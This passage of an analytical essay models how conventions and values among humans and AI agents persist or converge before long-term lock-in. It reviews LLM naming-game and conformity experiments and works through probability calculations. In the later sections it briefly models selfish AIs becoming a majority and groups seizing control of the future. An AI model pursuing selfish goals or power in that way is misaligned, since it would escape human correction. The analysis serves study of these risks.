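So far, agents in the coordination game have always chosen the convention with the higher payoff, but real agents make mistakes. In 1990, Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that small random shocks can single out one outcome in the very long run, even in a model with several attractors. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, likewise found that continual mistakes "drastically reduce the set of equilibria".

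Suppose ten agents all use English. In each period, every agent picks the convention that would have worked better in the previous period, but has a 5% chance of picking the other one by mistake. If four agents use the code by mistake in the same period, each of the other six finds that four of its nine possible partners (44%) used the code. That is above the tipping share, so the population soon switches. Four or more simultaneous mistakes happen about once in 1,000 periods. Switching back to English requires six or more, which happen about once in 360,000 periods. Over a very long time, the population therefore uses the code well over 99% of the time, whichever convention it started with. That share approaches 100% as the error rate falls towards zero, which is why theorists call the code stochastically stable.

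With 100 agents, the same argument requires 40 simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 10^25 periods. If a period lasts one second, that is more than 20 million times the age of the universe. Even AIs that reconsidered their choice a million times a second would wait more than 20 times the age of the universe. In a population of this size, knowing that the code is stochastically stable does not help predict the next thousand years.

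The wait becomes much shorter if the code's advantage grows. The table keeps the payoff for English at 2 points and the error rate at 5%.

| Points when both use the code | Tipping share | Typical wait, 10 agents | Typical wait, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 1,000 periods | 10^25 periods |
| 8 | 20% | 12 periods | 10 million periods |
| 18 | 10% | 2 or 3 periods | 35 periods |

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, separate these timescales with a vocabulary they developed with Richard Vaughan. In the short run, a population stays near its starting point. In the medium run it begins to respond to selection, and in the long run it reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it started. Its history stops mattering only in the ultralong run, when random shocks have carried it back and forth between basins many times. Mailath and colleagues' long-run equilibrium is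 an ultralong-run equilibrium in this vocabulary. Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan (1995), in *Musical Chairs*, show that the long run and the ultralong run require different mathematics. Over any finite period, a model without random shocks describes a large enough population well.

The length of the ultralong run depends heavily on how agents make mistakes. Binmore and Samuelson's agents are "muddlers", who drop a convention when they are disappointed with it and copy someone else, so they sometimes abandon one that was working well. A single mistake can therefore start a change of convention, and muddling can complete it. In an example with 100 agents, a tipping point of 33 and one mistake per 1,000 choices, muddling cuts the expected wait for a change from 1.7 × 10^72 periods to about 300,000.

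Muddling can also change which convention prevails. In the simpler model, the risk-dominant convention always prevails, but muddlers sometimes end up with the payoff-dominant one. So even forecasting the ultralong run requires knowing what kinds of mistakes agents make.

### Who meets whom

The enormous waits also depend on the assumption that agents meet at random. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines what a large population does if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but that the risk-dominant convention can take over in a reasonable time if agents interact only with a few neighbours.

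Suppose the 100 agents stand in a circle and each deals only with its two neighbours. An agent with one neighbour using the code and one using English averages 1.5 points with the code and 1 with English, so it chooses the code. If two neighbouring agents switch to the code by mistake in the same period, each gives the other a reason to keep using it, and the agents on either side of them switch in the next period. The code then spreads around the circle in about 50 periods. With a 5% error rate, two neighbours make the mistake together about once every five periods, while the 40 simultaneous mistakes happen once in 10^25 periods. Mistakes in the other direction die out, because an agent scores more with English only when both its neighbours use it.

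Local interaction also makes the wait less sensitive to the error rate. Binmore and Samuelson cite Ellison's comparison for 100 agents and a tipping point of 33. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the wait when agents have two neighbours, but multiplies it by more than eight billion when they meet at random.

Later work extends the result beyond the circle, which is a very artificial network. *The Dynamics of Social Innovation* (Young 2010) shows that a better convention can spread quickly through a society of any size if people belong to small groups that deal mostly with their own members. The convention takes hold in a few groups and spreads from there. Agents also have to make mistakes at a moderate rate, because nobody tries the new convention if mistakes are too rare, and agents can't stay coordinated on it if mistakes are too common. AI agents that almost never make mistakes could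 therefore keep a poor convention for longer than people would.

In *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, Montanari and Saberi find that convergence is slow in well-connected networks and fast in poorly connected ones, such as those where contacts depend on physical distance. Agents that can contact any other agent over the internet are closer to the slow case, while agents that work mostly inside one company are closer to the fast one.

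### Lingering near a state that is not the endpoint

A population that hasn't changed for decades may still be in a long transient. The 2018 review in *Science* by Hastings, Abbott and colleagues attributes some long transients to saddles, which attract a system from some directions and repel it in others. A saddle is like a mountain pass, where a ball rolling up slows near the top, almost stops, and then rolls down one side.

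The tipping share has a similar effect in the coordination game. Suppose each extra point of average payoff raises a convention's growth rate by 0.1 a year. If the code starts at 40.1%, it takes about 25 years to reach 42% and another 37 to reach 99%. If it starts at 39.9%, it takes about 25 years to fall to 38%, and English then takes over. Researchers using a survey with a margin of error of two percentage points could hardly tell these two populations apart for two decades, and might conclude that both had settled permanently at 40%.

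Disturbing the population would reveal the tipping share only slowly. Near that share, a small push grows instead of fading, but only by about 13% a year, so a push of one percentage point becomes 1.13 points after a year, a change too small to notice. Someone who knew the payoffs could calculate immediately that 40% was a tipping share, without observing the population.

Hastings and colleagues also warn that a long transient can end abruptly even if the environment hasn't changed recently. If the code suddenly spread after 25 quiet years, people would probably blame a new law or product, even though the cause was a difference of a fraction of a percentage point a generation earlier.

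### Conventions among language models

Recent experiments have tested whether AI agents form conventions like these, and how easily the conventions change. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a language model in a naming game. In each round, pairs of agents met at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was given a record of its last five meetings but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

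With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one name by round 15 and then kept using it indefinitely. Repeated runs ended on different names. Some names won much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no preference before the game started, because the agents responded differently to the same record of successes and failures depending on which letters were in it.

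In a version of the game with only two names, the researchers then added agents that always used the rival name. The share of these agents needed to overturn the established name ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. One model's groups abandoned the less favoured name without outside pressure. The range was narrower for people in a laboratory experiment that *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes. Computer bots made up 15% to 35% of each of the ten human groups, and the tipping point was around 25%.

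Chance has less effect on the outcome in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations of different sizes choosing between two words. In one case, the favoured word won 63% of runs in a small population and all of them in a large one. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. This threshold was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another.

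These runs show that random early events don't change the outcome in a large population, but they all began with agents that had no memories, so they don't show that every starting mix leads to the same outcome. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that in some cases the other word is also a stable equilibrium, though large populations never reach it when they start from scratch. A population that already used that word could keep it.

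De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, varied the starting mix of opinions. They gave 50 agents a choice between two opinions, and at each step showed one agent what all the others thought and asked for its view. When agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B were asked whether to classify gender by self-identification or biological sex, groups that started evenly split always moved towards self-identification, while groups that started with only 10% supporting it almost always ended up favouring biological sex. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups using the same model favoured renewables from every starting mix.

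A single formula fitted nearly all the models and questions. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and h how much they lean towards the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

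For example, suppose β is 1.5 and h is 0.05, a slight lean towards the first opinion. If more than about 42% of a large population starts with the first opinion, 94% end up holding it. If fewer do, only 9% end up holding it, despite the lean. At the same β, if h is above about 0.14, there is only one endpoint and the starting mix no longer matters. Gemma is in the range with two endpoints for more than 60% of the 100 pairs of opinions.

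De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 to the other side, and the group stayed there after they left. On the energy question, the group returned to its original view once the agents left, even when there had been 225 of them. Temporary pressure can therefore have a lasting effect, but only where a second attractor exists.

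Other experiments suggest that interaction may explain less of this agreement than it appears to. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 models in 9,115 runs of several social experiments. Convention formation was the only finding that held up when the set-up details changed. But much of the agreement came from the copies' shared preference for certain names. When each agent saw the list of names in a different order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth.

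Agreement may also remain incomplete. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical group had three or fewer conventions left after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of groups had reached a single convention in the early part of the experiment. The falling number of conventions doesn't show whether the remaining mixture is permanent or would eventually disappear.

### Whether an early norm would last

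Suppose English becomes the normal language among AI agents because people insist on reading the messages while agents are new. The calculations above suggest that English could outlast that insistence by a very long time, even though the code is more efficient. English would be most secure if agents dealt with partners from across the economy, since the few agents that tried the code would keep meeting partners that couldn't use it. It would be less secure if agents worked in small groups, or if the code became much more efficient.

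The experiments support part of this by showing that groups of agents can keep a convention after the original reason for it has gone. But the naming game rewarded its agents for matching, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* points out that researchers already knew such rewards produce conventions. The names were also equally useful, whereas a business norm may cost money to keep. A norm of honest accounting, for instance, would face constant pressure from firms that could gain by breaking it while others kept it, so it might not be an attractor.

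Each experiment also used copies of a single unchanging model, whereas real developers keep replacing their models. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that in groups of agents running on one DeepSeek model, a committed 3% could overturn one convention in favour of another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. The size of such differences varied from model to model, so a norm that was secure among this year's agents might collapse after an upgrade. Some pairs of conventions never settled, but most conventions fell into a fairly consistent order of strength, which suggests that loops like rock-paper-scissors are uncommon among them.

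Shared software also undermines the assumption behind the longest waits, that agents make mistakes independently. If one developer supplies 40 of the 100 agents, a single faulty update could switch them all to the code at once. If the chance of such an update is 1 in 1,000 per period, English would last about 1,000 periods on average instead of 10^25. If ten developers each supply ten agents and face the same risk independently, at least four would have to make the same mistake in the same period, which would happen about once in five billion periods. Their risks would not be independent if they copied one another's code or trained on the same data.

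## Calculating whether convergence comes before lock-in

A large population of AI agents might take longer than the age of the universe to switch from English to a more efficient code through random mistakes. Long before then, a world government could permanently require one or the other. Lock-in could interrupt selection, saving and reflection in the same way, so a forecast has to compare how long each process takes with how soon lock-in might come.

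### A constant yearly rate of lock-in

Suppose lock-in happens at a constant rate r per year, and a process needs T years to reach its endpoint. The chance that the process finishes first is

e^(−rT).

If r is 2% a year, a process that needs 20 years has a 67% chance of finishing before lock-in, and one that needs 200 years has about a 2% chance. These inputs, like those in the calculations below, are illustrative, because nobody knows the real rate of lock-in.

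Tarsney uses the same formula in his model of lasting changes. He finds r the hardest of his inputs to estimate, so he gives results for rates from one in ten per year down to one in ten billion per year.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. If every lock-in event removed all the variance, his estimate would give a rough figure of a one-in-three chance of lock-in by 2100, or about 0.5% a year. At that rate, the 200-year process would have a 34% chance of finishing before lock-in. The rate would be higher if it also counted events that remove only part of the variance.

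The chance that the process finishes before lock-in depends only on the yearly rate of lock-in, r, multiplied by the number of years the process needs, T. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once it can replace human researchers. If this made a 200-year process ten times faster and lock-in ten times as likely each year, the process would take 20 years, but its chance of finishing before lock-in would still be 2%. AI improves those odds only if it speeds up the process more than it speeds up lock-in.

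T is usually uncertain too, so the probability that convergence comes first is the average of e^(−rT) over the possible values of T. This can be very different from e^(−rT) calculated at the average T. For example, a process that is equally likely to take 20 years or 200 has a 34% chance of finishing before lock-in, while one that will certainly take 110 years has an 11% chance.

Radice (2022), in *Effects of mortality on stochastic search processes with resetting*, studies a more extreme case, a particle that moves at random along a line until it hits a target or dies. If it can't die, it is certain to hit the target eventually, but the average wait is infinite because some particles wander a very long way in the wrong direction. Suppose half of these particles would arrive within 50 years if none of them died. With a death rate of 2% a year, Radice's formula gives each particle a 39% chance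 of reaching the target, a figure that can't be inferred from the certainty of eventual arrival or the infinite average wait.

### The state when lock-in happens

If lock-in comes before a process has finished, the state at that moment matters more than the endpoint. In the two-type model of selection, a type that starts at 1% of the population and has a growth-rate advantage of s per year takes ln(99)/s years to reach half. If lock-in happens at a constant rate r, the type's chance of reaching half before lock-in is 99^(−r/s). The table uses r = 2% a year.

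| Selection advantage s (per year) | Share if lock-in comes after 50 years | Chance of reaching 50% before lock-in | Chance of reaching 99% before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6% | 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 83% | 69% |

The kind of lock-in determines what the middle type in the table gets. A permanent treaty that divided resources according to current shares would give it 60% of the future, while a permanent constitution written by the majority could give it control of everything. If lock-in came ten years earlier, the type would have only 36% of the population, so it would lose about a quarter of the future under the treaty and all its control under the constitution.

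Values could also change a great deal before anyone locks them in. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik expects so much change that the values that finally last may seem completely alien to people today. He thinks it would be very surprising if, of all the forms of life that have existed on Earth, 21st-century humans were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years. This is a fairly weak reason to doubt that lock-in will come soon, because earlier humans and other animals had no way to fix their values permanently, and the first generation that can do so will be unusual whenever it lives.

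### A thousand years out of a billion

Slow convergence alone doesn't refute a limit argument about the distant future. A process that takes 1,000 years to converge uses up only a millionth of a billion-year future, so its endpoint describes almost all of that future unless something stops or redirects the process first.

The exact length of the future makes little difference here. Tarsney cautiously estimates that Earth will stay habitable for 500 million years, and 1,000 years is one part in 500,000 of that. If civilisation lasted until the last stars burned out, in about 100 trillion years, 1,000 years would be one part in 100 billion.

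The same slowness does mean that the long-run equilibrium can't be used to forecast this century. A type that starts at 1% of the population with s = 0.01 will reach only 2.7% after 100 years, even if it is certain to make up the whole population in a million years.

The risk of interruption is much more serious for processes that run into the distant future. If the chance of lock-in is r = 2% a year, a 1,000-year process has about a 1 in 500 million chance of finishing before lock-in. For at least an even chance, r would have to average no more than about 0.07% a year, or 1 in 1,400, over the whole thousand years.

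Lock-in must also last if it is to prevent convergence. Tomasik compares a civilisation that preserves its goals to a golf ball that stays in a hole until an outside force knocks it out. Suppose lock-in comes after 50 years of selection on average, lasts 10,000 years and then breaks down, and that selection resumes from where it stopped. A type that needs 1,000 years of selection would go through about 20 periods of lock-in and take over after roughly 200,000 years. That is 0.02% of a billion years, so temporary lock-in delays the endpoint but does not make it irrelevant.

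### A rate that rises or falls

The rate of lock-in may jump when AI becomes able to enforce rules. MacAskill expects explosive technological progress to produce many of the means of control within years or decades, so the future might go quite suddenly from wide open to largely settled. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that very stable institutions might only become possible some time after AGI arrives, because AIs with the right stabilising features could take longer to develop.

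If r changes over time, the sum of the yearly rates replaces rT in the formula. Suppose the rate is 0.2% a year for 20 years and 10% a year after that. The type with s = 0.1 needs 46 years to win a majority, and its chance of doing so before lock-in falls from 40% to 7%. The type with s = 0.5 needs only nine years, and its chance rises from 83% to 98%. This pattern helps processes that finish before the jump and greatly reduces the chances of most that don't, so the jump acts almost like a deadline.

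The rate could also fall after the transition. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, models extinction both as a constant risk and as a risk tied to particular transitions. Lock-in might be more like the second. If the AI transition carried a single 50% chance of lock-in, and the rate afterwards was only 0.01% a year, a 1,000-year process would have about a 45% chance of finishing before lock-in, instead of 1 in 500 million.

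Even a rate that low has strange consequences if it stays constant for long enough. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of extinction leaves a 10^−43 chance of surviving for a million years, and objects that this basically assumes a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible. Likewise, assuming a constant 0.01% yearly rate of lock-in means assuming that society can't stay open for a million years.

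Tarsney partly defends constant rates. The dangers that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new ones may replace them if they fade. He also notes that uncertainty about r has much the same effect as a falling rate. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.2% or 10% a year. If 50 years pass without lock-in, the lower rate becomes about 99% likely, and the expected rate drops from 5.1% to 0.3%. Using 5.1% throughout would give a 200-year process a 1 in 27,000 chance of finishing before lock-in, when the correct figure is 34%.

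### Partial lock-in

Lock-in may stop one process and leave another running. For example, a treaty that permanently fixed who owned each star system could end the competition for territory, but the owners could keep thinking about what to do with their stars. Selection and reflection would then need separate values of r.

Some lock-in events would guarantee that competition continued. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of many independent groups sending settlers into space in different directions, which makes global coordination permanently impossible. If the total rate of lock-in events is 2% a year, and half are of this kind while the rest stop selection for good, a 200-year selection process has about a 51% chance of eventually reaching its endpoint. The chance would be 2% if every lock-in event stopped selection.

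A weaker form of lock-in might slow selection without stopping it. If an agreement in year 50 cut the middle type's advantage from 0.1 to 0.01, the type would take another 419 years to go from 60% to 99%, instead of 42. The delay would greatly affect the next few centuries but have almost no effect on the next billion years.

Lock-in can also happen without anyone enforcing it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from people whose beliefs they have reinforced. The researchers found sudden, sustained drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions, which is what such a loop would produce. But their definition of lock-in requires a belief to become dominant and persistent, and a drop in diversity doesn't show that any belief will last.

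There may be no single moment of lock-in to put into the model. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, people who weren't ready to fix their values could first make society stable in other ways. Over hundreds of years of reflection, they might then grow more confident in their values, until they were very unlikely to change them. In that case reflection would itself cause the lock-in, and asking which came first would make little sense.

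### Who locks in the future, and when selection starts

In the model, lock-in is an outside event. But if competition changes what people or AIs value, as Assadi warns, selection may influence who causes lock-in and what they choose.

A small group can also have a large chance of locking in the future. After 50 years, the type with s = 0.01 makes up only 1.6% of the population. If each of its members is ten times as likely as anyone else to seize control, the type has a 14% chance of being the one that locks in the future. Slow selection is therefore less reassuring when the trait being selected is a desire for power.

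Once someone has secure control, selection may stop mattering. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that evolutionary forces wouldn't constrain an immortal dictator who held all the power in the world. The outcome would then depend mainly on the dictator's preferences, including any that selection had already shaped.

The selection advantage may change too. If Assadi is right that rapid technological change disrupts selection, s could be close to zero during the transition and larger afterwards. If the middle type had no advantage for 30 years and then an advantage of 0.1, it would make up 7% of the population in year 50 instead of 60%. Tomasik, by contrast, suggests that AI could speed up changes in values unless people worked hard to prevent them, because a computer's goals are much easier to edit than a human brain.

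### Three claims in the model

Three of the main limit arguments depend on different quantities. In the table, the selfish AIs and the patient people both start at 1%, and patient people's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. Reflection takes 20 years, and there is a 20% chance that it has a shared, benevolent endpoint.

| Claim | Chance if r = 0.1% | Chance if r = 2% | Chance if r = 10% |
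|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish AIs become a majority (s = 0.5) | 99% | 83% | 40% |
| Patient people own half of all wealth (s = 0.01) | 63% | 0.01% | practically 0% |
| Reflection converges on benevolence | 20% | 13% | 3% |

**Selfish AIs spread.** This claim depends mainly on the selection advantage, s. With r at 2%, cutting s from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces the chance of a selfish majority from 83% to 0.01%. Other changes matter much less at s = 0.5. Raising r to 5% reduces the chance to 63%, and starting from one AI in a million reduces it to 58%. If developers and customers select against selfishness strongly enough to make s negative, the selfish share shrinks from the start, and a later lock-in helps selfish AIs only by preserving the share they have left.

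The claim that patient wealth prevails depends mainly on how long saving can continue without interruption. Even if patient people's wealth grew five percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would have only a 16% chance of owning half of all wealth before lock-in if r, the annual chance of lock-in, were 2%. But a lock-in that made property rights permanent would help them, so r should include only events that end the accumulation.

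Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that machines could make wealth a more lasting source of influence. As Tomasik explains the argument, machines might adopt their owners' values more reliably than children or employees do, and investments might produce more of the world's income. Someone with 1% of all wealth could then expect to keep 1% of the influence. Tomasik replies that investors back different companies, wars destroy capital in some countries but not others, and everyone else can band together to take a rich group's money. Christiano accepts that actual shares could vary considerably and claims only that they would stay constant on average.

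Such losses can greatly delay patient savers. Suppose lock-in never happens, but each year there is a 1% chance that war or confiscation sends the patient group back to 1% of all wealth. With a one-point advantage, the average wait before the group owns half rises from 460 years to about 9,800. That is still a tiny fraction of a billion years, so the claim could fail for as long as recorded history and hold afterwards.

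**Reflection converges.** The result depends most on c, the probability that reflection leads people and AIs from their present starting points to the same benevolent endpoint. The chance of getting there before lock-in is c × e^(−rT). If c is 20%, r is 2%, and reflection takes 20 years, that chance is 13%. Making reflection instant would raise it only to 20%, while raising c to 80% would raise it to 54%.

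Forethought considers the argument that c is high because any civilisation that passed some moral threshold would be drawn towards the best possible future, as a planet's gravity captures an object that comes close enough. Forethought doubts that there is only one such attractor, partly because someone with complete power might learn what was good and not act on it.

If a shared endpoint exists, starting again can help reflection, although it only hurts saving. In Radice's model, returning the particle to its starting point about once every 28 years raises its chance of reaching the target from 39% to 42%, because it cuts short the longest detours. If moral reflection wanders as the particle does, people might similarly benefit from sometimes returning to their original premises.

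People could also try to postpone lock-in. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. If such measures prevented lock-in completely for 30 years and r were 2% afterwards, a process of reflection that needed 50 years would have a 67% chance of finishing before lock-in, compared with 37% without the delay. But the delay would also give selection more time to operate. The chance that a selfish type with s = 0.1 would win a majority before lock-in would rise from 40% to 73%, unless people used the delay to restrain that type as well as to reflect.
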